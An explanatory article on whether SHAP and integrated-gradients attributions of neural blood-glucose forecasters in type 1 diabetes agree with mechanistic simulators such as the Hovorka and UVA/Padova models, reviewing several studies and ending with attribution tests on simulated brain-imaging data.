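# Checking feature attributions of neural physiological models against mechanistic simulators

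## Glucose physiology, simulators and Shapley values

A neural network can predict a physiological signal such as blood glucose with small errors and still contain relations that contradict physiology, for example that insulin raises glucose. Researchers look for such faults with feature attribution methods, which assign each input a number for how much it contributed to a prediction. They need a standard to compare these numbers with, and a mechanistic simulator can provide one. It computes a virtual patient's response by solving equations for physiological processes, and these equations fix in advance how insulin and food act. Type 1 diabetes is the main test case because its treatment produces long records of glucose, insulin and meals, and physiologists have been writing equations for the same processes since at least the 1970s.

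### Type 1 diabetes and its records

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system damages the beta cells of the pancreas. These cells make insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into muscle and fat and limits how much the liver releases. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* puts the number of cases worldwide in 2025 at 9.5 million. People with the disease take insulin under the skin, by pen or pump, and try to keep their glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, the target range used in *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction* (Prendin, Pavan and colleagues, 2023). Glucose below this range (hypoglycemia) is immediately dangerous, and sustained glucose above it (hyperglycemia) damages the eyes, nerves and kidneys over time.

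A continuous glucose monitor (CGM) measures glucose about every five minutes in the fluid between cells rather than in the blood, so *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* describes its readings as a noisy proxy for blood glucose. Boiroux's (2012) thesis on automatic insulin delivery models the passage of glucose from blood to that fluid with a time constant of 15 minutes, then adds sensor noise. A network trained on CGM records therefore learns to predict a slightly delayed and slightly inaccurate version of blood glucose.

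Insulin is delivered as a continuous background supply, called basal insulin, and as single larger doses, called boluses. A pump releases basal insulin at a rate that differs from person to person, while the person takes a bolus for a meal or to correct a high glucose reading. Some pumps now adjust the basal rate automatically using the CGM signal, but even these hybrid closed-loop systems need the wearer to enter the carbohydrate in a meal before they can calculate its bolus (Emerson, McConville and Guy, 2023, *The Safety Challenges of Deep Learning in Real-World Type 1 Diabetes Management*).

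Meals and boluses occur together because people estimate the carbohydrate in a meal and take insulin for it at the same time, in a dose that Prendin and colleagues call almost proportional to the carbohydrate. Record-keeping strengthens this association because most people enter carbohydrate only to get a bolus calculated. Food eaten without a bolus often goes unrecorded, including the 15 to 20 grams of fast sugar that doctors advise for a low glucose reading. In home records from 18 users of closed-loop systems, Emerson and colleagues measured a rank correlation of 0.32 between insulin doses and carbohydrate.

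An invented example shows how this affects learning. Suppose that a gram of carbohydrate raises someone's glucose by 3 mg/dL, that a unit of insulin lowers it by 20 mg/dL, and that the person always takes one unit for every 10 grams. A 60-gram meal with its 6 units then changes glucose by 180 − 120 = +60 mg/dL. A false model in which carbohydrate does nothing and each unit of insulin *raises* glucose by 10 mg/dL also gives +60, and it matches the true model at every meal size. Only departures from the habit, such as a correction bolus without food or a snack without insulin, can distinguish the two models, and people tend not to log such snacks.

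### Compartment models

Simulators avoid this problem because their authors write the direction of each effect into the equations. The usual building block is the compartment, a store that holds some amount of a substance and drains at a rate that depends on the amount. The model that Roman Hovorka and colleagues published in *Nonlinear model predictive control of glucose concentration* (2004) uses two of them in a row for insulin under the skin:

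dS₁/dt = u − S₁/tmax

dS₂/dt = (S₁ − S₂)/tmax

Here u is the rate at which the pump or pen delivers insulin, S₁ and S₂ are the amounts in the two stores, and tmax is a time constant in minutes. Insulin enters the first store, drains into the second, and passes from there into the blood at the rate S₂/tmax.

The response to one dose follows in a few lines. Let a dose U enter the first store at time zero, with nothing delivered afterwards. The first store then empties exponentially, so S₁ = U·exp(−t/tmax). Putting this into the second equation and solving it from an empty second store gives S₂ = U·(t/tmax)·exp(−t/tmax). The rate of entry into the blood is S₂ divided by tmax:

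rate = U · t · exp(−t/tmax) / tmax²

The factor t makes the curve rise from zero, and the exponential eventually pulls it down. The slope is proportional to (1 − t/tmax)·exp(−t/tmax), which is zero at t = tmax, so the rate peaks there. Boiroux, Finan and colleagues use a tmax of 55 minutes for insulin in *Optimal Insulin Administration for People with Type 1 Diabetes*. With that value, one unit (1,000 milliunits) enters the blood at no more than about 6.7 milliunits a minute.

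The same equations give insulin on board, the estimated amount of insulin from earlier doses that has yet to act. *Personalized blood glucose prediction* computes it as the sum of the two stores in a chain of this kind. In the Hovorka chain, that sum is U·(1 + t/tmax)·exp(−t/tmax), so 74% of a dose is still under the skin when absorption peaks at 55 minutes, and about 7% remains after four hours.

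Food follows the same chain with different constants. *Mathematical meal models for simulation of human metabolism* (Jørgensen, 2023) identifies the two stores as the stomach and the small intestine. A factor, 0.8 in the version of Boiroux and colleagues, sets the fraction of carbohydrate that becomes usable glucose, and the time constant is 40 minutes. Glucose from a meal therefore reaches the blood faster than insulin taken at the same time. According to the equations, 40 minutes after a simultaneous meal and bolus, 26% of the meal's usable glucose has reached the blood but only 17% of the insulin has. This is why glucose tends to rise after a bolus, even though the bolus does not cause the rise.

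Boiroux and colleagues simulated a 50-gram meal with optimal insulin dosing from mealtime onward. The virtual patient avoided hyperglycemia only if the insulin's time constant was as short as the 40 minutes for food.

Insulin absorption into the blood peaks at 55 minutes, before insulin's effect peaks. In the full Hovorka model, insulin in the blood drives three further delayed quantities. One controls the movement of glucose from blood into tissue, another controls its disposal there, and the third suppresses the liver's release of glucose. They decay at rates of 0.006, 0.06 and 0.03 per minute, equivalent to time constants of roughly 167, 17 and 33 minutes. The blood gains glucose from the gut, the liver and the tissues, and loses it to the brain, the tissues and, at high concentrations, the urine. A comparison of an attribution with "the Hovorka curve" has to specify whether the curve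 shows insulin entering the blood or glucose falling, since the two have different shapes and peaks.

The values of 55 minutes for insulin and 40 minutes for carbohydrate also vary. In the distribution from which Boiroux draws virtual patients, the range within one standard deviation of the average is about 44 to 74 minutes for insulin and about 31 to 51 minutes for carbohydrate. *Personalized blood glucose prediction* uses a population value of 50 minutes for carbohydrate.

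### The three main simulators

The minimal model is the oldest of the three models in common use. Richard Bergman and Claudio Cobelli built it in 1979 as the simplest description that fitted experiments with injected glucose. It has two equations, and Bergman (2021) recalls in *Origins and History of the Minimal Model of Glucose Regulation* that it worked only once they let insulin act after a delay. The original does not model insulin under the skin or food in the gut, and later researchers often add these. *Long-Term Glucose Forecasting Using a Physiological Model*, for instance, joins Bergman's equations to Hovorka's two absorption chains.

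The Hovorka model combines those absorption chains with two glucose compartments and the three insulin actions. Researchers use it mainly to design algorithms that control insulin pumps.

The UVA/Padova simulator, from the University of Virginia and the University of Padova, is more detailed and includes 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Current versions also model glucagon, the hormone that raises glucose. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the simulator in place of animal trials for some insulin treatments. Simglucose, an open-source copy of the 2008 version, has 13 equations, which *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (Esponera and Cinà, 2025) lists in full.

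Despite their difference in size, the UVA/Padova and Hovorka simulators model insulin absorption in nearly the same way. Both send insulin through two stores under the skin. In UVA/Padova, the first store holds clumped molecules and the second holds single ones, and a little of the clumped insulin passes directly into the blood. Pompa, Panunzi and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison among three maximal mathematical models of the glucose-insulin system*, show that this becomes identical to the Hovorka chain if the direct route is closed and the two remaining rates are equal. In their parameter table, the rate for the direct route is only 0.0018 per minute, while the other two are 0.0164 and 0.0182 per minute, which correspond to time constants of 61 and 55 minutes. Agreement between the two simulators on how insulin is absorbed is therefore weak independent confirmation.

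Unlike a real patient, a simulated one can go through the same day twice under identical conditions. A researcher can change a single dose in the second run and subtract one glucose trace from the other. The difference is the response curve for that dose, the change in glucose over time that it causes, all else equal. This works even when every simulated meal comes with its usual bolus, because the extra dose is given in only one run.

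### What a neural forecaster takes in and puts out

A neural glucose forecaster is a function with many adjustable weights that predicts later glucose from recent measurements. Prendin and colleagues used a long short-term memory network, which carries information from one time step to the next. They fed it the current CGM reading, insulin delivery and carbohydrate intake, and trained versions to predict glucose 30 and 60 minutes ahead.

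Emerson and colleagues gave their network a four-hour window in five-minute steps, with nine inputs at each step, including glucose, insulin, carbohydrate, estimates of the insulin and food still to act, the person's weight and average basal rate, and the hour of the day. The network predicted only the next reading, five minutes ahead, to limit the effect of inputs it could not see. If a person takes a large bolus ten minutes into a half-hour forecast, for example, the network has no record of it when it makes the prediction, so it learns to attribute the fall in glucose to earlier inputs. Longer horizons are more useful to patients, but they make it harder to link an input to its effect.

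Training adjusts the weights until the predictions come close to the recorded glucose values. Emerson and colleagues penalised some mistakes more heavily, such as predicting too high a value when glucose was near the low range, but the target was still the recorded glucose. Training does not penalise a network for getting the separate effects of insulin and food wrong, so long as their sum is right. That may be good enough for an alarm that warns of a coming low, but not for software that uses the network to compare possible doses and recommend one, because it relies on predictions for doses the person did not take.

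### Shapley values

Feature attribution is meant to split a single prediction among the inputs that produced it. The most common method in this field comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how players who earn a payout together should divide it, given what every smaller group of them could have earned. When the method is applied to a neural network, the inputs are the players and the prediction is the payout.

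Take a forecaster with two inputs, a meal and an insulin dose, and suppose that we have its prediction for every state of knowledge:

| Known inputs | Predicted glucose (mg/dL) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 120 |
| Meal only | 200 |
| Insulin only | 90 |
| Both | 150 |

If the meal is revealed first, the prediction rises from 120 to 200, a gain of 80. If it is revealed after the insulin, the prediction rises from 90 to 150, a gain of 60. The meal's Shapley value is the average over the two orders, +70. Insulin changes the prediction by 90 − 120 = −30 if it is revealed first and by 150 − 200 = −50 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is −40. The two values sum to +30, the difference between the prediction with nothing known, 120, and the final prediction, 150.

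With n inputs the same averaging gives

φⱼ = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input j, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The difference on the right is what input j adds to the set. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before j. For two inputs both fractions are one half. For three inputs they are a third for the empty set, a sixth for each single input and a third for the pair.

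Ponce‐Bobadilla, Schmitt and colleagues (2024), in *Practical guide to SHAP analysis*, list the four conditions that single out this formula:

- The values add up to the full payout.
- Two players who add the same to every group receive the same value.
- A player who never adds anything receives zero.
- If a game consists of several smaller games, a player's value is the sum of that player's values in each.

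Shapley proved that no other rule meets all four. Štrumbelj and Kononenko brought the idea to machine learning in 2010, and Lundberg and colleagues later turned it into SHAP, the family of methods and software that most studies use. SHAP can only approximate Shapley values for most networks, because the number of input combinations doubles with each added input. Emerson and colleagues use a window of 48 steps with nine inputs each, or 432 numbers, and nobody can run a network on 2⁴³² combinations. Ponce‐Bobadilla and colleagues describe one SHAP method that samples combinations and others that use the network's internal structure.

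The sign of a Shapley value is easy to misread. Prendin and colleagues work out the case of a linear forecaster, where an input's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by its difference from its average. Suppose insulin has a weight of −20 mg/dL per unit, which is the right direction, and the average dose is 2 units. A dose of 5 units then has a value of −60 mg/dL, and a dose of zero has a value of +40 mg/dL. The positive value is correct because less insulin than usual does mean higher glucose than usual. A positive value would be worrying for a dose above the average, which one can check by plotting the values against the doses rather than reading a single value.

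The formula also takes the partial predictions v(S) as given without specifying where they come from, and much of the dispute over these methods is about this choice. A trained network cannot run with an input missing, and entering zero for insulin would mean that the person took none, not that the dose is unknown. So the software must replace the missing input with values from background data, a set of reference inputs. It can draw these values regardless of the inputs that are kept (marginal removal) or draw values that are likely given those inputs (conditional removal). This rule is the value function, and changing it can change the 200 and the 90 in the table, and therefore the attributions, while the network stays the same.

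Integrated gradients is another attribution method, for networks whose output changes smoothly with their inputs. It averages the network's sensitivity to each input along a straight line from a chosen reference input to the actual one, then multiplies each average by the change in that input. The attributions add up to the difference between the predictions for the actual and reference inputs, so the reference has the same role as background data in SHAP.

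### Patient, simulator, network and attribution

Checking an attribution against a simulator involves four things: the patient's body, the simulator, the trained network and the attribution. In the patient's body, insulin lowers glucose at a particular speed. The simulator is a set of equations that approximates such a body. The network is a function fitted to records of what the patient ate, injected and measured, and the attribution summarizes that function at one input. Only the network and the attribution are directly linked by calculation, and a mismatch between the attribution and the simulator can arise at any point in the chain.

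Suppose a network's attribution for a large bolus is positive while the simulator shows glucose falling. The network may have learned the joint effect of meal and bolus and attributed it to insulin, which is the fault most researchers look for. But the network may also be sound, and the positive attribution may come from substitute inputs absent from its training data, such as a large bolus with no food. The simulator may also be wrong, since its average time constants may not fit this person, and Emerson and colleagues note that such models cannot fully account for exercise and stress.

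SHAP attributions can disagree with a simulator even when the network, SHAP and the simulator all work as intended. Prendin and colleagues imagine a network that misreads the effect of carbohydrate because unrecorded exercise lowers glucose at the same time. High carbohydrate then gets a low or even negative attribution. The network may still predict well from those records, and SHAP may describe it correctly, while the simulator is also right that carbohydrate raises glucose. They disagree because the attribution reflects what tends to follow a meal in this person's life, whereas the simulator isolates the effect of the meal itself. Prendin and colleagues therefore warn against using SHAP to find causes, but hold that its values can help someone with physiological knowledge spot a badly trained network.

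Attributions can be checked more directly when the network is trained on simulated patients, because the simulator's equations generate the records and are therefore the truth about them. Esponera and Cinà trained a network on virtual patients from UVA/Padova, using a method that pushes parts of the network to follow the simulator's causal structure. They note that if the equations are wrong, training aligns the network with the wrong equations. An attribution from such a network could then match the simulator exactly and still be wrong about a real patient.

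## The case for comparing attributions with known physiology

Researchers who favour comparing attributions with known physiology object to the usual practice of training several networks and keeping the one with the smallest prediction error. They argue that attributions can reveal when a network has learned a wrong relation despite its small error. They consider physiology a fair standard because the effects of insulin and food were established by experiments that didn't rely on the daily records that mislead the network.

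### Why a small error proves little

A forecaster that ignores insulin can be almost as accurate as the best one available. Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, compared seven trained forecasters on records from four clinical trials in type 1 diabetes. One of them, a linear model called DLinear, handles each signal separately, so its glucose forecast cannot depend on insulin. In one trial, DLinear's root-mean-square error, a measure that gives large misses more weight, was 23.1 mg/dL an hour ahead, compared with 22.0 for the best model. Three models that received insulin data had larger errors than DLinear in that trial. In the other three trials, DLinear's error was 2.3 to 4.8 mg/dL higher than the best model's, so error partly reflects what a forecaster leaves out, but the increase is small.

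Ibrahim, Banjar and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Forecasting accuracy is not enough*. They trained separate networks for 13 people in Manchester and for the 12 people in OhioT1DM, a public dataset with eight weeks of records per person. At 60 and 120 minutes ahead, every network had a larger error than a rule that repeats the last glucose reading and so cannot represent any treatment. This was partly because the networks predicted five minutes at a time and used their own predictions as inputs for the next step, so errors built up. Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that the result holds for networks that predict an hour ahead directly, and in Namazi and Shakeri's comparison the same rule had the largest error in all four trials.

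Training can also reward a network for treating insulin as if it raised glucose. One reason is that people take insulin with food. Automated pumps are another. Zhang, Que and Wang (2026) explain in *PMB-NN* that learned associations mislead partly because a pump may deliver more insulin in response to glucose that is already rising. Dolatpour Fathkouhi, Lee and Shakeri (2026) likewise warn in *Interventional Flow Matching* that a model can fit such records while linking insulin with rising glucose.

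Namazi and Shakeri measured the misleading association between insulin and higher later glucose in virtual patients whose insulin came from a simulated pump controller. In the ordinary simulated records, later glucose had a correlation of 0.45 with basal delivery and 0.46 with boluses. When they changed the insulin and kept everything else the same, the correlations became −0.93 and −0.90. A network trained on the ordinary records is exposed only to the positive association, and more records of the same kind would repeat it.

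### Two networks trained on one person's records

Prendin and colleagues built two forecasters to show that choosing between models by their error can select the wrong one. They used the records of one woman in OhioT1DM, training on her first six weeks and testing on her last ten days. They chose her because she logged meals and insulin more consistently than the other participants. Another participant logged only 31 of at least 141 expected meals, and a network cannot learn the effect of carbohydrate from records that omit it.

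Both forecasters are long short-term memory (LSTM) networks with a single layer of 64 units and the same inputs. The first network receives the inputs directly, so each insulin dose or meal appears as a spike at the time of entry. In the second, two filters first spread each dose or meal over time along a standard absorption curve, so the network receives estimates of the insulin and food still to act. The insulin curve lasts six hours, and the carbohydrate curve is the slower of two standard ones. Training cannot change the filters, and Prendin and colleagues used population values for their constants rather than fitting them to this woman.

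| | Without filters | With filters |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error, 30 minutes ahead (mg/dL) | 21.43 | 21.67 |
| Root-mean-square error, 60 minutes ahead (mg/dL) | 33.16 | 33.45 |
| Overall direction of insulin's SHAP values | Raises glucose | Lowers glucose |
| Time in range in the dosing test, 30-minute forecasts | 60.9% | 80.7% |
| Time in range in the dosing test, 60-minute forecasts | 60.9% | 79.2% |

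The two networks' errors differ by less than 0.3 mg/dL, and the network without filters is slightly more accurate at both horizons. Both networks predict changes in glucose equally early. Anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked the network without filters or had no reason to prefer either.

SHAP clearly distinguished the networks with filters from those without. Prendin and colleagues plotted the SHAP values for every training example and coloured each point by whether the input was high or low, so that readers would not mistake a positive value for a small dose for a fault. In the 30-minute network without filters, large insulin doses tended to raise the glucose forecast, while carbohydrate sometimes raised and sometimes lowered it. In the 60-minute version, carbohydrate correctly raised the forecast, but insulin still did not lower it. With the filters, carbohydrate mostly raised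 the forecast and insulin mostly lowered it at both horizons.

They also examined single predictions from the network with filters, and the SHAP values make physiological sense both at dinner and at night. For a dinner of about 90 grams of carbohydrate with a bolus of more than 5 units, the values were +0.76 for carbohydrate, −0.27 for insulin and −0.1 for the current glucose reading. At night, with no food and only basal insulin, the values for carbohydrate and insulin were zero and the forecast depended only on glucose.

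The dosing test asked whether this difference would matter to a patient. Two hours after a meal, if glucose was above 180 mg/dL, a simple program used one of the networks to choose a correction bolus. It tried a range of doses and picked the one with the lowest cost:

cost = (forecast glucose − 120)² + 10 × dose²

The first term penalises forecasts far from the target of 120 mg/dL, and the second discourages large doses. Suppose that the forecast without extra insulin is D above the target and that each unit lowers it by s. The cost is then (D − s × dose)² + 10 × dose², which is smallest at

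dose = s × D / (s² + 10)

If the network forecasts that insulin raises glucose, s is negative, and the calculated optimal dose is the smallest possible, zero. The network without filters recommended no insulin in any of the five post-meal periods that Prendin and colleagues tested. The network with filters recommended a median of one bolus per period, totalling 4.3 units with 30-minute forecasts and 2.4 units with 60-minute forecasts. Each period lasted eight hours and contained no later food or correction in the original record. To estimate the effect of the extra insulin, Prendin and colleagues used ReplayBG, which fits physiological equations to a stretch of records and reruns it with different doses. In these simulations, the median time in range rose from 60.9% to 80.7% with no time below range, but the results depend on how well the equations fit.

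The dosing test agrees with the SHAP plots but adds less evidence than the 20-point gain suggests. All five periods began with a meal, glucose was above range for a median of 39% of the time, and it was never low in the typical period, so almost any network that recommended a moderate correction would have helped. A network that ignored insulin would also have recommended nothing and scored 60.9%, so the test cannot distinguish a missing response to insulin from a reversed one. The test also could not show the worst consequence of a reversed sign, which is that the formula recommends insulin to someone heading for a low, because D and s are both negative when the forecast is below the target. The program ran only above 180 mg/dL, which largely excludes that case.

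The same formula shows that the right sign for insulin's effect is not enough for safe dosing, because two networks that pass a check of direction can give very different doses. When the forecast is 100 mg/dL above target, a network whose forecast falls by 0.5 mg/dL per unit of insulin gives a dose of 4.9 units, while one whose forecast falls by 3 mg/dL per unit gives 15.8 units.

Prendin and colleagues warn against using SHAP to find causes because unrecorded exercise, stress, alcohol, illness and the menstrual cycle could all give an input a misleading attribution. The check is still useful, because someone choosing a network for dosing needs to know whether its forecast falls when insulin goes up. A network that has the direction wrong is unsuitable whatever caused the mistake. A narrower concern is that the result comes from one unusually careful patient and may not generalise to others.

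### Eighteen people's records against the Hovorka curves

Emerson and colleagues went further and compared attributions with a simulator's curves. They used records from the OpenAPS Data Commons, a collection donated by 184 people who mostly use home-built automated insulin systems. They kept data from the 18 people whose software logged every dose, including the default basal rates, and who had supplied details such as their weight. This left about 1.6 million time points covering a combined 19 years of everyday life.

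The forecaster was a dilated recurrent network, which carries information forward through time and has connections that skip over steps, so it can pick up slow patterns as well as fast ones. The comparison models were the Hovorka model and a hybrid network whose structure forces insulin to lower glucose and carbohydrate to raise it. The unconstrained network's median error was 1.9 mg/dL lower than the hybrid's and 3.5 mg/dL lower than the Hovorka model's.

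The network's advantage was largest when glucose was low, at 3.5 and 5.5 mg/dL. Emerson and colleagues suspect that unlogged sugar explains this, since it makes glucose rise for no recorded reason. A model constrained by physiology cannot predict that rise from the record, but an unconstrained network can adapt to it by learning a false relationship. If they are right, part of the network's accuracy came from learning that false relationship. The Hovorka model was also at a disadvantage because they set its parameters from default values and each person's weight, without tuning them to that person's glucose.

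To compute the attributions, they drew 1,000 glucose trajectories at random and used a version of SHAP designed for large networks. Each four-hour window has a separate insulin input for every five-minute step, so the attributions can be plotted as a curve over time. The attribution for the input 11 steps back, for example, shows how a dose affects the forecast 55 minutes later. Because this version of SHAP assumes independent inputs, they removed the network's estimates of active insulin and food, but the doses and meals were still correlated at 0.32.

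In the network, insulin lowered glucose most at 45 to 55 minutes, close to the Hovorka model's peak in insulin activity at 55 minutes. Carbohydrate raised glucose most at 10 to 25 minutes, too early compared with the model's peak at 40 minutes. Emerson and colleagues suggest that people inject before eating but log both events at the time of the injection. That would make food seem to act later than it does, so it cannot explain the early peak.

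The rest of the curves contradicted physiology. They showed insulin raising glucose sharply five minutes after the dose, and its average effect over the full four hours was an increase of 0.08 (standard error 0.04). They also showed carbohydrate lowering glucose at 50 minutes and, more strongly, at 95 minutes. Emerson and colleagues trace the main errors to meals and boluses that occur together. The network attributes the early rise in glucose to the bolus, although the food causes it. Glucose then peaks between 57 and 100 minutes after a meal and starts to fall as the insulin's effect outweighs the food's, and the network attributes this fall to the meal.

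### Filtering and relabelling

Emerson and colleagues then tried two ways to correct the training data for food that people ate but did not record. *Filtering* removes days on which a person's carbohydrate intake was unusual, on the assumption that a low total often means missing meals. It cut the data from 1.6 to 1.1 million points. *Relabelling* adds the missing meals. The researchers ran the Hovorka model alongside the records, looked for places where real glucose differed from the simulation, and searched for the meal size and time that best explained the difference. This raised the average from 5.34 to 6.65 meals a day. After relabelling, the network was therefore compared with the Hovorka model on data created partly with that model.

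The table gives the average attribution in each hour after a meal or dose. The last column gives the distance between the network's curve and the Hovorka curve, using a measure that allows for shifts in time.

| Input and training data | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbohydrate, unaltered | +0.25 | −0.08 | −0.01 | +0.08 | 12.9 |
| Carbohydrate, filtered | +0.32 | +0.33 | −0.27 | −0.66 | 20.2 |
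| Carbohydrate, relabelled | +0.10 | +0.41 | +0.16 | +0.25 | 9.8 |
| Insulin, unaltered | +0.11 | −0.03 | +0.02 | +0.16 | 32.4 |
| Insulin, filtered | −0.11 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.19 | 23.6 |
| Insulin, relabelled | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.41 | 29.3 |

Emerson and colleagues conclude that relabelling was the better repair because it brought both curves closer to the Hovorka model, and the distances support that. They also write that both repairs made insulin's effect purely negative over the four hours, but after relabelling the fourth hour is +0.41, the largest value for insulin in the table. The four relabelled values average about +0.03, so insulin still slightly raises glucose overall. They do acknowledge that relabelling works less well in the fourth hour.

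They also write that relabelling turned carbohydrate's effect from negative to positive, but in the unaltered network the effect was already positive on average and in the first and fourth hours. The third-hour value, −0.01, was within one standard error (0.02) of zero. Relabelling corrected the negative second-hour value and made all four values positive. The text also gives the improvement in the carbohydrate distance as 3.3, but the tabulated values differ by 3.1.

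Filtering had the opposite result. It made insulin's effect negative in every hour, as it should be, but carbohydrate then lowered glucose strongly in the third and fourth hours, and its average effect over the four hours became negative. Neither repair produced a network with the right signs for both inputs, and the false insulin rise at five minutes remained after both. Emerson and colleagues expected the rise to remain, since neither method changes the timing of boluses relative to recorded meals.

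Although these corrections weaken the claim that the repairs worked, they give more reason to examine attributions. The hourly curves show which relation each repair fixed and which it damaged, and prediction error could not have shown this. The comparison between the unaltered network and physiology also remains valid for insulin, although for carbohydrate the network's error is in the timing rather than the overall direction.

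### How recent studies read SHAP plots

SHAP has become common in glucose prediction since 2023, but most researchers compare its output with what a clinician would expect. *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management* (2026) applies it to a system that recommends insulin doses. Bolus doses have SHAP values between −10 and +5. Higher doses tend to lower the prediction, and large meals raise it. The study presents SHAP as a way for clinicians to understand the system's decisions and validate its safety. The directions are right, but that is a minimum requirement for a dosing system, and the plot does not show whether the effects have the right size or timing.

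Studies outside type 1 diabetes also judge attributions by whether they match expectations. *Noninvasive Interstitial Glucose Estimation Using Wearables and Machine Learning* (2026), which covers healthy people and people with obesity, describes the directions of the leading inputs' effects as biologically plausible. *LLM-Powered Prediction of Hyperglycemia and Discovery of Behavioral Treatment Pathways* (2025) calls its SHAP values consistent with clinical understanding. For example, sitting raises the predicted risk of high glucose and standing lowers it. But in the same plots, eating less sugar raises the predicted risk, which the researchers explain by other factors that correlate with sugar in their participants' diets.

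That explanation may well be correct. Emerson and colleagues gave the same explanation for their network's false insulin effect and treated it as evidence that the network was unsafe. If researchers count plausible signs in a model's favour and blame implausible ones on the data, no model can fail the check.

Other studies use SHAP in ways that could not reveal a reversed sign. *Enhanced glucose forecasting using recurrent neural network and advanced feature engineering* (2026) reports the average size of each input's SHAP values without their sign. The largest are 13.0 for average glucose over the past hour and 5.0 for the recent trend. The listed inputs are all summaries of past glucose, the time of day or the day of the week, so there is no insulin effect to check. *Personalized glucose prediction using in situ data only* (2025) ranks carbohydrate, starting glucose and the previous four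 hours' trend as the most important inputs for the size of the glucose rise after a meal. Such rankings show which inputs a model relies on, but a network that had learned the wrong sign for insulin could produce an equally sensible ranking. The 30-minute network without filters did so, with glucose first and insulin second.

The review *Artificial Intelligence for Blood Glucose Level Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes* (2026) recommends using SHAP to check whether a low-glucose warning rests on a plausible pattern, such as a recent bolus, or on unstable model behaviour. It adds that an input's importance can depend on time lags and on correlations with other inputs. Other researchers expect patients to use the output directly. *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models* (2026) says that SHAP explanations of hypoglycemia risk give immediate insight to people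 who wear a glucose monitor and to their clinicians.

Some research groups have a simulator available and still do not use it to check the attributions. Ur Rehman, Contreras and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable cluster-based learning for prediction of postprandial glycemic events*, trained sets of decision trees on records from 179 adults to predict whether glucose would go too low or too high in the four hours after a meal. Carbohydrate and bolus size had SHAP values of both signs and did not stand out individually, so they calculated interaction values for the pair. These values average the following difference over sets of the other inputs:

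v(both) − v(meal only) − v(insulin only) + v(neither)

For the two-input forecaster used above to introduce Shapley values, the difference is 150 − 200 − 90 + 120 = −20, so insulin lowers the forecast by 20 mg/dL more when the meal is known than when it is not.

For large meals with large boluses, the interaction was mostly positive in both the low-glucose model and the high-glucose model. Ur Rehman and colleagues read the first result as a sign that the combination makes lows more likely, and the second as a possible sign of too little or badly timed insulin. Both readings could be right, because a large meal with a large bolus leaves more room for error in either direction. But a positive interaction shows only that the pair adds more risk than the two inputs add separately, and a negative interaction would have been just as easy to explain.

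They could have tested these interpretations with their simulator, which was based on the Dalla Man model, another set of equations for glucose and insulin. They simulated ten virtual adults for 120 days each to evaluate their dosing program, which reduced the time below 54 mg/dL from 4.6% to 2.9% and increased the time above 180 mg/dL from 6.8% to 11.2%. They could also have used the simulator to check whether large meals with matching boluses produce more lows and more highs than small ones. Such a test would be even more direct for *Hybrid Digital Twin Framework for Personalized Diabetes Management* (2026), which applies SHAP to a model trained on glucose data from a mathematical simulation.

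A simulator makes the check harder to pass because it fixes the time course in advance. A network in which insulin lowers glucose strongly five minutes after a dose would satisfy the expectation that insulin lowers glucose, but in the Hovorka equations, with a time constant of 55 minutes, only about 0.4% of the dose has reached the blood by then. The timing matters for a program that chooses doses, because a patient who trusts the network's forecast may take more insulin when the first dose seems not to have worked.

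Researchers can make this kind of comparison with little extra effort when a model produces a time course. *SSMCGM-Stream* (2026) describes a forecaster that learns how the influence of each input rises and fades, with peaks near 30 minutes for carbohydrate and 65 minutes for insulin. If these curves represent absorption, they can be compared with the ranges Boiroux uses for most virtual patients. The insulin peak falls within the range of about 44 to 74 minutes, and the carbohydrate peak is just below the range of 31 to 51 minutes. The study also uses attributions to identify recent insulin and exercise as the drivers of individual low-glucose forecasts. Agreement on the peaks makes the insulin attributions more credible but does not test them, because the learned curves are part of the model and the attributions are a separate calculation on its output.

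## The case for testing attribution methods on simulated data first

Checking attributions against physiology assumes that the attribution method is correct. Prendin and colleagues, for instance, blamed the network without filters when SHAP showed insulin raising its forecast, but SHAP can produce a wrong sign. Some researchers therefore want an attribution method to recover known answers before they rely on its results for patients. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) compared attribution methods on about 45,000 brain scans, using prediction tasks for which they knew where the signal came from. They found systematic failures in common tools.

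Patient records rarely contain a known answer, but a simulator can supply one, in four steps:

1. Simulate two groups of records that differ in one known way.
2. Train a network to tell the groups apart, or to predict an outcome that the known difference affects.
3. Apply the attribution method to the trained network.
4. Score how well the attributions recover the known difference.

For the last step, *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* suggests relevance mass accuracy, the share of the total attribution that falls on the inputs that truly matter. If 4 of 400 inputs matter, randomly spread attributions score about 1% and a perfect method scores 100%. The score measures only location, so a test for glucose forecasters would also have to check the direction and timing of each effect.

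### Simulated brain activity

A 2025 preprint, *Explainable AI techniques for dynamic functional brain imaging*, applies this procedure to functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The known difference is a shift in the balance between excitation and inhibition, or how much the neurons in a region drive or suppress each other's activity. Some theories of autism propose that this balance is disturbed.

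The researchers simulated scans with recurrent neural networks, which let them explore many settings under close control, and with The Virtual Brain, an open-source simulator they used for biological realism. *Brain Modelling as a Service* (2021) explains that the simulator uses differential equations to represent the average behaviour of the neurons in each region, and a map of the brain's nerve-fibre bundles to determine how the regions influence each other. The researchers altered the balance in particular regions, so they knew which ones a good attribution method should pick out. They did this with a human map of 68 regions and a mouse map of 426.

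Integrated gradients and another method, DeepLift, identified the altered regions under difficult conditions, including subtle alterations, alterations in only 1% of regions, and noise with ten times the power of the signal (−10 decibels). One percent of the mouse map is about four regions, whereas a single region is 1.5% of the human map. The result held for three attribution methods and for different choices of reference input.

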